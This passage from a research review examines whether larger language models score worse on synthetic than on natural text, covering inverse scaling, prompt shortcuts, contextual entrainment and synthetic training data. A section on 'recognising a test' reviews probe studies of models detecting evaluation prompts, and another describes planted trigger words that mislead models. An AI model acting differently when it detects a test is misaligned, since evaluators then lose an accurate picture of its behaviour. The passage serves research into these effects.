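| Antonyms | 91 → 38 | 91 → 45 | 92 → 43 |
| Random words | 14 → 18 | 28 → 28 | 7 → 9 |
| Paraphrase | 47 → 42 | 60 → 55 | 81 → 55 |

Excluding the random words, accuracy fell by an average of 41 points when the structure came from another topic. The average falls for the three model sizes were 43, 36 and 46 points, so larger models did not consistently lose less or more. Instruction-tuned models gave similar results.

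The paraphrase results come closest to supporting the claim that larger models lose more. When the paraphrases came from the wrong topic instead of the right one, the base models' scores fell by 5 points at the two smaller sizes and by 26 at 13 billion parameters. But the 13-billion model did no worse than the 7-billion one on the wrong topic, and its gap was wider only because it did much better on the right topic. Among the instruction-following versions, the 13-billion model scored higher than the 7-billion one on the right topic (84% against 75%) but lower on the wrong topic (50% against 63%). No change of measurement scale can remove this reversal, but the reversal comes from only one pair of models, and the 1-billion model scored lower than both on the wrong topic, at 44%.

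It is debatable whether the models were wrong to follow sentence structure. Given "There is a fundamental association linking Tarn-et-Garonne with its corresponding", one model wrote "river" instead of "France". The region is named after two rivers, so "river" is a reasonable continuation. Training had made sentence structure a good clue to which fact was wanted, and the test then made that clue misleading. Some of the antonym versions also fail to reverse the meaning, since something that "lacks a superficial detachment" is presumably attached. Accuracy with random words never exceeded 28%, so the sequence of parts of speech alone was not enough to produce the answer.

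The experiment therefore shows that models of all three sizes can learn to link structure to topic from text designed to teach that link. It doesn't show whether ordinary web text teaches one as strong. Shaib and colleagues looked for the same effect in existing models, using public instruction data that OLMo-2 had trained on. They had the models label the mood of tweets, with some words replaced by synonyms. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 scored 85% with familiar templates and 48% with unfamiliar ones, while GPT-4o fell from 69% to 36%. But they counted a template as familiar if the model answered correctly with its exact wording and unfamiliar otherwise, so some of the drop comes from how they sorted the templates. On this measure, GPT-4o lost less than GPT-4o-mini on three of four tasks.

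### Irrelevant words and false statements

Models can also pick up patterns from the prompt. One example is contextual entrainment, the tendency to favour a word simply because it has just appeared. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured how this tendency changes with the number of parameters. They put a short text containing a wrong word before an unfinished sentence such as "The capital of Germany is" and recorded how much the text raised the model's score for that word.

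The score is a logit, the raw number that a model gives each token before turning all the numbers into probabilities. The researchers fitted the rise in the wrong word's logit, E, to a power law,

E(N) = a·N^b

where N is the number of parameters. A negative b means that larger models are less affected. The last column of the table shows what the Cerebras-GPT exponent implies for a model with ten times as many parameters.

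| Text before the question | Example | b, Cerebras-GPT | b, Pythia | Effect of 10 times the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −0.330 | −0.26 | × 0.47 |
| Related fact | "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris." | −0.135 | −0.09 | × 0.73 |
| Unrelated fact | "The water is warm." | +0.091 | +0.08 | × 1.23 |
| Random word | "Calculator." | +0.217 | +0.16 | × 1.65 |

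From the 111-million-parameter Cerebras-GPT model to the 13-billion-parameter one, the boost from a false statement fell from 9.69 to 2.30, while the boost from a random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97. The larger Cerebras-GPT models also trained on more text. But the same split appears in the Pythia models, which all trained on the same amount, so extra parameters are enough to produce it. In the published version, Kukreja and colleagues extended the Pythia range down to 14 million parameters.

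A single logit can be misleading, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Comparing the wrong word's boost with the right answer's is safer, and both trends still hold. With a random word in front, the difference between the two boosts grew from 0.73 to 2.18, so the text multiplied the odds of the random word against the right answer by 2.1 in the smallest model and by 8.8 in the largest. With a related fact, the same factor fell from about 300 to 1.7.

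Neither trend measures how many answers changed. If "Berlin" starts out a million times as probable as "Calculator", multiplying the odds by 8.8 makes no practical difference. In Golsefid's mathematics tests, adding unneeded background did not lower o4-mini's score. Still, the difference between the trends is a good reason to expect results to vary with the kind of synthetic text. Larger models may lose relatively more on templates filled with arbitrary words and relatively less on coherent passages that contain a false claim.

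### How the question is phrased

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) also used false statements, testing 31 models from four families. A typical prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland. The model can give the answer it memorised in training (Warsaw) or the one in the prompt (London). Larger models tended to give the memorised answer more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between parameter count and the share of memorised answers. This agrees with the finding that false statements sway larger models less.

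The phrasing of the prompt could outweigh any effect of model size. With a plain question-and-answer format, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave the memorised capital 0.0% of the time and the 32-billion-parameter model 2.1%. When the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is", the figures were 95.0% and 95.2%. Dropping "Of course" lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's figure to 71.0%.

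Fouilhé and colleagues tried five phrasings on every model. In the Pythia family, the difference between the highest and lowest share of memorised answers across these phrasings grew from 22.6 points at 160 million parameters to 89.8 points at 12 billion. Larger Pythia models were therefore more sensitive to phrasing, perhaps partly because the smallest ones had memorised few facts. The difference did not grow steadily with size in the base versions of Qwen3, where it was 83 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 92 at 8 billion and 72 at 14 billion.

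Neither answer is clearly wrong, so these swings are not losses of accuracy. A user might want the model to accept the statement about London or to correct it, and "Of course" arguably hints at a correction. But swings this large suggest that format could distort a comparison between natural and synthetic items presented in different formats, as in Yang's study of *ziji*. Testing both kinds of item in several formats would show how much the format contributes.

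### Earlier evidence that larger models do worse

Researchers were looking for tasks that defeat larger models well before these studies. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, describe a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, that offered money for examples of inverse scaling. It drew 99 submissions and awarded prizes to 11. The organisers measured scale by training compute and proposed four causes:

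- **Strong priors.** The model prefers a familiar sequence to what the prompt asks for. In one task, it has to repeat a sentence that contains the misspelling "prios". Small models usually copied it, while larger ones more often corrected it to "priors".
- **Unwanted imitation.** The model copies bad habits from its training text. In the winning example, larger models had more trouble with a standard inference: if P implies Q and Q is false, P must be false.
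- **A distracting easier task.** Adding "not" to a question reverses its answer, but a model may answer the question as if the "not" were missing.
- **Misleading examples in the prompt.** The prompt shows several good bets that won and bad bets that lost, then asks about a bet whose outcome was a matter of luck.

The misspelling task is the closest of these to overfitting as defined here. Knowing that "priors" is the usual word helps a model repeat normal sentences but makes it fail on the edited sentence. People agreed with the task's answers in every case checked, so flawed items did not cause the failures.

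The contest shows that such failures can happen, but not how common they are, because entrants searched for them. Some of the failures also disappeared in larger models. On several of the winning tasks, Google's PaLM models got worse with size and then better again, a pattern called U-shaped scaling. On another task, where a new instruction is inserted into the prompt, performance first improved with size and then declined. A trend across small models is therefore a poor guide to how larger ones will perform, and the contest's models were much smaller than today's.

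Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) reported in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* that larger models rely more on shortcuts in the prompt. They gave a model four labelled reviews and added a meaningless trigger only to the reviews with one of the labels. The trigger was either a single word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." They then added the same trigger to test reviews with a different label, which a model would get wrong if it had connected the trigger with the first label. The table shows the OPT models' average accuracy over four tasks, calculated from the published scores.

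| Parameters | No trigger (%) | Misleading word (%) | Misleading sentence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.5 |
| 2.7B | 82.7 | 77.3 | 51.9 |
| 6.7B | 86.8 | 77.4 | 57.3 |
| 13B | 90.0 | 71.1 | 57.1 |

With the misleading word, the largest model scored lowest even though it scored highest without a trigger, and this reversal again holds on any scale. But the three smaller models show no such trend. With the misleading sentence, the loss hardly varied, at 30, 31, 30 and 33 points. Tang and colleagues also point out that GPT-2 Large lost much more than the smallest GPT-2, but the smallest model was close to guessing to begin with, so its score could not fall much. The evidence for a general trend is therefore much weaker than their conclusion suggests.

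Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) later tested subtler shortcuts in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*. They trained models on reviews in which a word, a writing style or an irrelevant subject correlated with the rating, then reversed the correlation in the test. When "honestly" became a misleading clue to the emotion in a text, BERT's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 20.3%. They also tested Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and concluded that larger models were not necessarily more robust, which is a weaker claim than that larger models are less robust.

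### Evidence that larger models generalise more

Other studies suggest that larger models depend less on wording. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used influence functions, which estimate how much a training passage affects a model's response to a prompt. It took the ten English passages with the most influence on a model's response to an English prompt, then translated the prompt into Korean and Turkish. In a model with 810 million parameters, the English passages had almost no influence on its responses to the translated prompts. This influence grew with model size, up to the largest model tested, which had 52 billion parameters.

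An English passage and a Korean prompt share hardly any words, so patterns in English wording can't explain this. The larger models must have connected the two through something more general, such as their subject. The published comparison covers only two prompts, so it is better evidence that this happens than of how much model size matters.

Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, tested many more items, using 3,085 unfinished sentences that psychologists had written and at least 100 people had completed, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a". They compared the predictions of seven sizes of Pythia with people's answers and with those of a 5-gram model, which works like a bigram model but uses the previous four words.

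On sentences written for an experiment, the correlation between the Pythia models' predictions and the 5-gram scores fell from 0.57 at 70 million parameters to 0.44 at 2.8 billion, while agreement with people's answers generally improved. The larger models therefore relied less on short word sequences. This contradicts the simplest version of the overfitting explanation, in which larger models follow common wordings more closely. Jacobs and Grobol attribute the improved agreement partly to larger models' greater capacity to memorise.

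The result does not rule out reliance on subtler patterns, because a 5-gram model cannot represent a pattern spread over a whole sentence. Larger models may be better at learning such patterns. Jacobs and Grobol also counted sequences in Wikipedia rather than in Pythia's training data. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) avoided that problem by counting in each model's own training text, and Jacobs and Grobol cite it for the same finding on model size. Even the best Pythia model was far from matching human responses, giving a probability of only about 25% to words that three out of four people chose.

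Recent studies have tested whether models follow rules when familiar wording doesn't help, but they haven't compared model sizes. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to five models in plain English, without examples, and asked for text in those languages. The correct output looked unlike ordinary text, so relying on familiar wording would often give a wrong answer. For most of the rules, most of the models moved towards the correct output, and some translations were exactly right. However, the models still tended to drift back towards plausible-looking text.

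Wilson and Frank (2026), in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, tested whether people and models can use a made-up verb in a new sentence by relying on its grammatical form alone. The models succeeded only if they could give the new verb a meaning like that of an existing one. This matters for templates because a nonsense sentence offers no such meaning. The small average effect of rare words in *FreqBLiMP* suggests that the problem is limited when the words are real. How the problem changes with model size is unknown. *Humans and transformer LMs* (2026) reports that models learn abstract verb categories early, and it also lists model size as a question for later work.

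### Recognising a test

Recognising synthetic items as test material could make the gap grow with model size only if larger models were better at it and scored lower because of it. Researchers have studied only the first condition in models of different sizes, and they disagree about whether it holds.

Their usual tool is a linear probe. The researcher records a model's internal activity on prompts that look like tests and prompts that look like normal use, then calculates the average difference between the two, which gives a direction in the model's internal space. The researcher then uses the AUC to measure how well the positions of new prompts along this direction separate tests from normal use.

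*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applied this method to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and reported that recognition rises with size as a power law. It left the Qwen models out of the main analysis because of unusual results and suspected contamination. Those models did not follow the trend, so excluding them made it look more regular than it was.

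*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) repeated the test on 11 models, with more sizes per family. Manek also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test. Guessing would score 50%.

| Family | Parameters | Probe AUC | Correct when asked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5B → 1.5B → 3B → 7B → 14B → 32B | 0.71 → 0.79 → 0.79 → 0.69 → 0.75 → 0.73 | 56.0 → 49.2 → 47.5 → 59.0 → 61.5 → 58.8 |
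| Gemma 2 | 2B → 9B → 27B | 0.76 → 0.66 → 0.59 | 77.0 → 61.0 → 50.7 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B → 3B | 0.87 → 0.69 | 50.8 → 51.5 |

Among these models, larger ones were not consistently better at recognising tests. Recognition went up and down with size in Qwen and fell steadily with size in Gemma. The two measures also disagree, as the 1-billion-parameter Llama model had the highest AUC but was close to guessing when asked, and it gave a usable answer only 60% of the time. Two checks for contamination found no sign that the models had memorised the test prompts.

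Both studies calculated the AUC at every layer and reported the best one, which could favour larger models because they usually have more layers to choose from. A probe also shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Neither study compared web sentences with templates. To test whether recognition causes the gap, a researcher could measure recognition on the natural and synthetic items themselves, then add a realistic setting to both, such as a user asking for help with a draft. If recognition is the cause, the gap should shrink once the synthetic items stop looking like tests.

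### Answering at length

Larger models may also lose points because they write too much. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) tested 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,485 problems from five standard benchmarks. On 115 of the problems (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters scored an average of 28.4 points higher than models with at least 70 billion. Hakim suspected that writing at length led the large models to abandon correct answers.

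To test this, Hakim gave those 115 problems to three small and four large models, with and without an instruction to be brief. The instruction set a limit of 50 words for mathematics and 10 for reading questions.

| | Normal prompt (%) | Brief answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Small models | 84.4 | 81.3 |
| Large models | 40.2 | 66.5 |
| Small models' lead (points) | 44.2 | 14.8 |

The large models' typical answer shrank from 197 tokens to 78. They overtook the small models on the mathematics and science problems, but on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the small models' lead grew slightly, from 23.5 to 24.3 points.

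These figures almost certainly overstate the effect. Hakim chose the problems because large models had failed them and small models had not. Any change to the prompt would probably shift some answers, and on problems chosen this way, most shifts would help the large models and hurt the small ones. A control prompt that changed the wording but not the length would show how much of the 26-point gain came from brevity. Hakim also chose the large models partly because they tend to overthink, and calls the result an upper bound. Even if the whole gain is real, 26 points on 7.7% of the problems adds only 2 points to a model's overall score.

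Long answers could still contribute to the natural-synthetic gap in mathematics, where models write out their working. If a synthetic problem includes extra detail, a large model may discuss it at length and make a mistake. Answer length cannot explain a gap on minimal pairs, because the model writes nothing. In tests where models do write answers, researchers should record answer lengths for natural and synthetic text, then repeat the test with the same length limit for both.

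### Telling the explanations apart

Suppose a study finds that the gap grows with model size. The table lists results that would support or weaken each explanation.

| Explanation | Supported if | Weakened if |
|---|---|---|
| Surface patterns from training | Larger models lose more on faithful paraphrases and more often give the old answer when only the pattern remains | Larger models give the old answer less often once the meaning is gone |
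| Memorised test items | The gap grows on old natural items but not on new ones | It grows equally on both |
| Irrelevant words in the synthetic items | Removing those words helps larger models most | Removing them helps every size equally |
| Different question formats | The growth disappears when both kinds of text use the same format | It persists across several shared formats |
| Recognition of test text | The growth is concentrated in items that larger models recognise, and a realistic setting reduces it | Larger models recognise the items no better than smaller ones |
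| Answer length | Larger models write more on synthetic items, and a shared limit removes the growth | The growth also appears on minimal pairs |

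## Changing the training text to find the cause

Tests of finished models can show a gap between scores on natural and synthetic text, but they rarely show its cause. If the gap exists because web text lacks certain kinds of sentences, adding sentences of those kinds to the training text should close it.

Testing whether missing training text explains why a gap grows with model size requires at least four models: a small and a large one, each trained with and without that text. Suppose that without the text, the gap is 10 points for the small model and 15 for the large one. If adding the text reduces both gaps to 4 points, its absence explains the growth. If the gaps fall to 4 and 9 points instead, its absence explains part of the gap at each size but none of the growth.

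None of the studies below ran that experiment on matched natural and synthetic items. Most train models on synthetic text and test them on natural text, the reverse of the shift in the main question, so their evidence about it is indirect.

### Adding rare sentences to web text

Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, trained GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) on 100 million tokens of web text. On nine of the 67 BLiMP patterns, the model gave the acceptable sentence the higher probability less than half the time. For each of the nine, they trained a new model from scratch after replacing 1% of the web text with synthetic documents. A larger language model wrote these documents in many genres and included a sentence of the target pattern in each. The million synthetic tokens contained only about 3,000 such sentences. They also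 trained a control model with random synthetic text replacing 1% of the web text.

The table shows accuracy on five of the patterns, with invented sentences that follow the same templates.

| Acceptable | Unacceptable | Web text only (%) | Random synthetic text (%) | Matching synthetic text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the teachers who Maria admires will ever complain. | The teachers who only Maria admires will ever complain. | 20.9 | 17.0 | 69.4 |
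| It's herself who Maria admires. | It's herself who admires Maria. | 37.2 | 44.7 | 78.9 |
| Every guest was there dancing. | There was every guest dancing. | 23.4 | 12.6 | 51.8 |
| Had Maria ever complained? | Maria had ever complained. | 30.8 | 25.2 | 44.2 |
| The woman who admires the boys hurt herself. | The woman who admires the boys hurt themselves. | 49.0 | 50.4 | 46.0 |

Accuracy rose by 12 to 49 points on eight of the nine patterns, all except the one in the last row of the table, but stayed below 50% on two of those eight. Overall BLiMP scores generally held steady or rose slightly.

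Some of these changes may be noise, since models given text for one of the other patterns scored anywhere from 26.1% to 45.4% on the "only" pattern. But on all eight improved patterns, the model given the matching text beat every other model, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. About 30 sentences were enough to raise accuracy on the "herself who" pattern from 37.2% to 72.3%.

This result counts against the simplest version of the overfitting explanation. The model went through its training text 20 times and, by the capacity estimate of Morris and colleagues, had room to store all of it, conditions that favour memorisation. Yet most of the failures shrank or disappeared when the training text included a few thousand suitable sentences, even though 99% of the web text stayed the same. Too little exposure to the patterns explains the failures better than too many parameters.

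However, the model scored as low as 20.9%, far below chance, so something it had learned from web text must have made the wrong sentence more probable. The cause may be that "The" is a much more common opening than "Only", since minimal-pair scoring uses the probability of the whole sentence. The added documents would make "Only the ..." more familiar, which could raise the score even if the model learned nothing about where "ever" can go. Because the added sentences follow the same templates as the test, the experiment can't show whether the model learned a rule or a new surface pattern. Testing on natural sentences with the same constructions would help to distinguish the two.

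The experiment also can't show how the effect depends on size, because it used only one small model. Among larger published models, the overall BLiMP score rose from 83.4% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to 84.2% for the 70-billion one, but accuracy fell by 5 to 7 points on three of four weak patterns that Renduchintala and Bhatia list. On the "herself who" pattern, the 70-billion model scored 49.6%, far below the 78.9% of the small model with the added text. These drops look like inverse scaling on templated sentences, but the list contains patterns on which models typically do badly, and there are no natural scores to compare. Nobody knows whether 3,000 sentences would help a 70-billion-parameter model as much. It might learn from fewer examples, or training on 15 trillion tokens might have made its existing tendencies harder to change.

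### Adding a misleading pattern

Researchers can also add text that should make a model worse. In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Many models answer yes when every word of the second sentence appears in the first. This fails for "The judge was thanked by the lawyer", which does not imply "The judge thanked the lawyer".

Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, expected model-written examples to strengthen this habit. They trained versions of Llama-2-7B on different amounts of MultiNLI, a general inference dataset, and then on up to 73,080 more examples, which were either originals or written by another copy of Llama-2-7B. They tested the resulting models on MultiNLI and on HANS, a templated test designed to detect reliance on overlap.

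If the habit had grown stronger, MultiNLI scores would have risen while HANS scores fell. Of the six starting models, only the one first trained on 20,000 examples showed that pattern. The model trained on the full dataset also lost accuracy on HANS, but the loss did not grow steadily with the amount of synthetic data. Still, original examples usually improved HANS accuracy more, or hurt it less, than synthetic ones did.

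The effect may have been weak because overlap was only a slightly better clue to the answer in the synthetic data than in the originals. When overlap occurred, the answer was yes 92% of the time in the synthetic data and 90% in the originals. Overlap was more common in the synthetic data, however, occurring in 3.9% of the examples with the answer yes, compared with 1.6% in the originals.

Zhang and Pavlick then selected synthetic examples in which the answer was yes whenever there was overlap and no otherwise. Accuracy on the misleading HANS pairs fell towards zero. A surface pattern in the training text can therefore cause a model to fail on templated sentences if the pattern is reliable enough. The study used one model size, so it doesn't show whether larger models pick up weaker patterns.

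### Teaching altered languages to models of different sizes

*Scaling Makes It Possible* does vary model size. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on English text altered by a program, then tested them on more text altered the same way. All the models had previously trained on 18 trillion tokens, so they differ mainly in parameter count. The table shows the percentage by which a model's perplexity was higher on altered text than on the corresponding unaltered text.

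| Alteration | 0.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-numbered tokens moved before odd-numbered ones | 13.3 | 12.7 | 12.1 | 10.1 |
| Tokens shuffled in a fixed order for each sentence length | 21.8 | 22.4 | 22.5 | 17.0 |
| Everything after a marker reversed | 5.5 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| Singular or plural marker placed four words after the verb | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Tokens shuffled at random | 33.6 | 36.7 | 39.4 | 39.3 |

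A percentage gap in perplexity corresponds to a difference in loss, so these figures avoid the main problem with ratios of losses. For the four alterations that follow a rule, the gap was smallest in the largest model. Much of the narrowing happened between 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the gap for the fixed shuffle was flat up to 7 billion. Because the trend depends so heavily on one model, it needs to be confirmed in other models.

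For random shuffling, the difference in loss grew from 0.29 to 0.33. This is not good evidence of overfitting, because no model can learn to predict a random order. A larger model makes better use of normal word order, so it loses more when the order carries no information.

According to the paper, larger models cope with any alteration that leaves the meaning recoverable because they rely more on meaning and less on grammar. But larger models might instead be better at learning the rule behind the alteration. These results can't separate the two explanations, because the random shuffle removes both the rule and the meaning.

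The other evidence comes from switching off parts of a model, or adding noise to them, one layer at a time. Earlier research links lower layers with grammar and higher layers with meaning. Switching off higher layers generally did more damage, but in the 14-billion-parameter model the lower layers mattered more. The damage from losing a higher layer also shrank as models got larger, which could mean only that larger models cope better with losing any one part. The claim about meaning is plausible but weakly supported. The perplexities better support the narrower conclusion that larger models adapt to a regular but unnatural form at least as well as smaller ones when given examples of it.

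### Size and tolerance of synthetic training text

The remaining studies train on synthetic text and test on text that stands in for natural text. A difficulty in this direction need not imply one in moving from natural to synthetic text, because web text contains much of the vocabulary and grammar found in a template, while templates contain little of what is on the web. The studies are still relevant because they test whether a mismatch between two kinds of text harms larger models more, but their results conflict.

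Li and Zou (2026), in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, found that mixing synthetic text into the training data harmed larger models more when the amount of training was small or intermediate. They trained models with 16.1, 30.0 and 51.1 million parameters on Wikipedia text, either alone or in a mixture that was 90% synthetic, and measured the harm as the extra loss on real Wikipedia text after training on the mixture. The synthetic text came from DistilGPT-2, a small older model, with a sampling setting that makes unlikely words more frequent.

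Most of the paper is a mathematical analysis of a much simpler system, linear regression. There, "synthetic" examples have the same inputs as real ones but get their answers from a slightly wrong rule. When the model has trained for long enough, its error above the unavoidable minimum is roughly

D^(1−a) + T^(1/a−1) + p²(1 − D^(1−b))

where D is the number of parameters, T the number of training examples (slightly adjusted) and p the synthetic share. The constants a and b, both above 1, describe how the real task and the synthetic mistakes are spread over common and rare features. The formula leaves out constant multipliers, so it shows only how the error changes.

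As the model grows, the first term shrinks because a larger model can represent the real rule better, and the last term grows because it can also represent the synthetic mistakes better. With a and b both 1.5 and p = 0.9, going from 100 to 10,000 parameters lowers the first term from 0.10 to 0.01 and raises the last from 0.73 to 0.80. The synthetic examples hurt the larger model more, but its total error is still lower.

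The language-model result only partly matches this theory, which predicts that the extra harm to larger models should be clearest after long training. An experiment with image classifiers found this pattern, but in the language models the extra harm was clearest earlier. Mixing in synthetic text also reduced the amount of real text, so the model trained on the mixture saw only about 39 million real tokens out of 393 million. Some of the harm may therefore come from having less real text, which larger models might have used better.

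Du, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, reached the opposite conclusion. They fine-tuned Pythia models on several tasks, varying the share of synthetic examples. By their estimate, a 410-million-parameter model loses a tenth of its accuracy when about 15% of the examples are synthetic, and a 12-billion-parameter model does when about 27% are. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K with no synthetic examples and with 30%. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

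| Parameters | No synthetic (%) | 30% synthetic (%) | Drop (points) | Drop (share of original score) | Ratio of error rates | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 8.2 | 5.1 | 3.1 | 38% | 1.03 | 0.51 |
| 1.4B | 15.7 | 11.8 | 3.9 | 25% | 1.05 | 0.33 |
| 6.9B | 24.1 | 19.3 | 4.8 | 20% | 1.06 | 0.28 |
| 12B | 28.6 | 24.1 | 4.5 | 16% | 1.06 | 0.23 |

The largest model lost less than the smallest as a share of its original score and in log-odds, but it lost more points. Li and Zou measured a plain difference in loss, so the conflict with their result is partly due to the choice of measure.

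The study is also weak evidence for two other reasons. Each model seems to have trained on its own unfiltered output, and a model that solves 29% of the problems will write better examples than one that solves 8%. The larger models may therefore have had better synthetic text rather than more tolerance for it. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. It gives both 19.3% and 23.8% for the same condition, and its formula for the safe synthetic share produces about 11% for the smallest model and 16% for the largest, not the 15% and 27% it reports.

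### The interpolation threshold

One theory might explain why larger models sometimes lose more and sometimes less. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) also analysed regression on a mixture of real examples and synthetic ones with slightly wrong answers. They predict that the effect of size reverses at the interpolation threshold, where a model has just enough parameters to fit every training example exactly.

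An invented case shows why the threshold matters. Suppose the true rule is y = x. A real example gives y = 1 at x = 1, and a synthetic example wrongly gives y = 1.3 at x = 1.1. A model with one parameter, y = wx, can't fit both examples exactly. Its best fit has a slope of about 1.1, so it predicts 2.2 at x = 2 instead of 2. A model with two parameters, a slope and an intercept, can fit both exactly, but only with a slope of 3, so it predicts 4 at x = 2. The synthetic error distorts the second model's prediction far more because that model has just enough parameters to fit the error exactly.

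With many more parameters than examples, a model can fit the data in countless ways. The usual fitting methods tend to find the solution with the smallest weights, whose output tends to fluctuate less between examples. Errors in the synthetic examples then do less damage, though still some. The harm from synthetic data therefore rises with model size up to the threshold and falls beyond it, another case of double descent.

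The word "collapse" can make the harm sound larger than it is. In the simplest version of the theory, the test error is roughly

σ²d/n + p²c²

where σ² is the noise in the answers, d the number of input features, n the number of examples, p the synthetic share and c² the size of the synthetic mistakes. More data shrinks the first part but not the second, so progress eventually stops. But with 1% synthetic data, the second part is only 0.0001c². If σ² and c² are equal, it matters as much as the first part only when there are 10,000 examples per feature.

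The threshold for a language model depends on what counts as an example. If each token counts as an example, the threshold is about one token per parameter. The capacity estimate from Morris and colleagues gives a similar figure.

The theory seems to reconcile the two results if data is measured in tokens per parameter. Li and Zou used between 0.5 and 24 tokens per parameter, so most of their models were too small to fit their data exactly, and the theory predicts that larger models should lose more in that case. Du and colleagues fine-tuned on small datasets, such as the several thousand training problems of GSM8K, which provide far less than one token per parameter, so larger models should lose less.

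The details fit the theory badly, though. At the smallest budget, Li and Zou's two larger models had more parameters than tokens, so the harm should have started to fall with size. But the harm was greater for larger models at small budgets too. If we also count the 300 billion tokens from the Pythia models' original training, those models had between 25 and 730 tokens per parameter, and the theory predicts the opposite of what Du and colleagues report.

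The theory's own language-model test also suggests a different threshold. Dohmatob and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124, 166 and 204 million parameters entirely on synthetic children's stories. Larger models had a lower test loss when trained on fewer than about 10 billion tokens, and smaller models had a lower one above about 30 billion. If the switch marks the threshold, it lies between 50 and 240 tokens per parameter. All of Li and Zou's models would then be on the side where larger models should lose less, but the larger ones lost more.

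That test measures harm only indirectly, because it compares the losses of models trained on synthetic text without subtracting the losses of equally large models trained on the original text. A language model also wrote the original stories, so neither set was natural text by the definition used here. The threshold reasonably explains the results for regression models, but it does not reconcile the language-model results. Differences in the measure, the source of the synthetic text and the stage of training explain that conflict at least as well as the threshold does.

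### Rephrased web pages and synthetic textbooks

In much larger experiments, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, 2025) trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, and measured their loss mainly on natural text from many sources. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote the synthetic text, which consisted of rephrased web pages and new textbook chapters.

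The results depended heavily on the kind of synthetic text. Rephrased pages alone were no better than ordinary web pages, but with larger amounts of training text, a mixture of one third rephrased and two thirds ordinary pages reached the same loss as ordinary pages alone 5 to 10 times faster. Textbooks alone gave a notably higher loss. For models with 1 billion parameters, a mixture with one third textbooks began to outperform plain web text after about 20 billion tokens, but one with two thirds textbooks did worse than plain web text.

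To study the effect of model size, Kang and colleagues kept the training text at 50 billion tokens and dropped the training-token term from the first section's loss formula before fitting it. Curves fitted to models with up to 2 billion parameters predicted the losses of 3-billion-parameter models with an average error of 0.30%.

Synthetic text became somewhat less useful as models grew. Rephrased pages alone fell behind ordinary web pages, a mixture with two thirds rephrased pages became slightly worse than one with one third, and the advantage of a mixture with one third textbooks shrank. The trend is in the same direction as in Li and Zou, but the differences are small, and some appear mainly when the curves are extended to 400 billion parameters. A model of that size trained on 50 billion tokens would have eight parameters for every token, which is far from normal practice.

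A finer search with models of 200 million to 1 billion parameters gave less uniform results. The best share of pages rewritten in a clear, encyclopaedic style stayed near 30% at every scale. The best share of pages rewritten as questions and answers fell from about 50% to 30% as models and training sets grew, while the best share of textbooks rose from under 5% in the smallest configurations. The effect of scale on how much synthetic text a model tolerates therefore depends on the kind of synthetic text, even when the web text, model design and tests stay the same.

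The regression theories predict that any fixed share of synthetic data leaves a lasting penalty, but Kang and colleagues estimate a lower irreducible loss for every mixture than for web text alone. The theories assume that the real training examples come from the same source as the test, so synthetic examples with different answers can only make the model less accurate in the long run. Unfiltered web pages don't perfectly match the test texts, so rephrased pages can supply something useful that the unfiltered pages lack. The benefit doesn't seem to come from more similar vocabulary, because the unfiltered pages had the word frequencies closest to those of the test texts.
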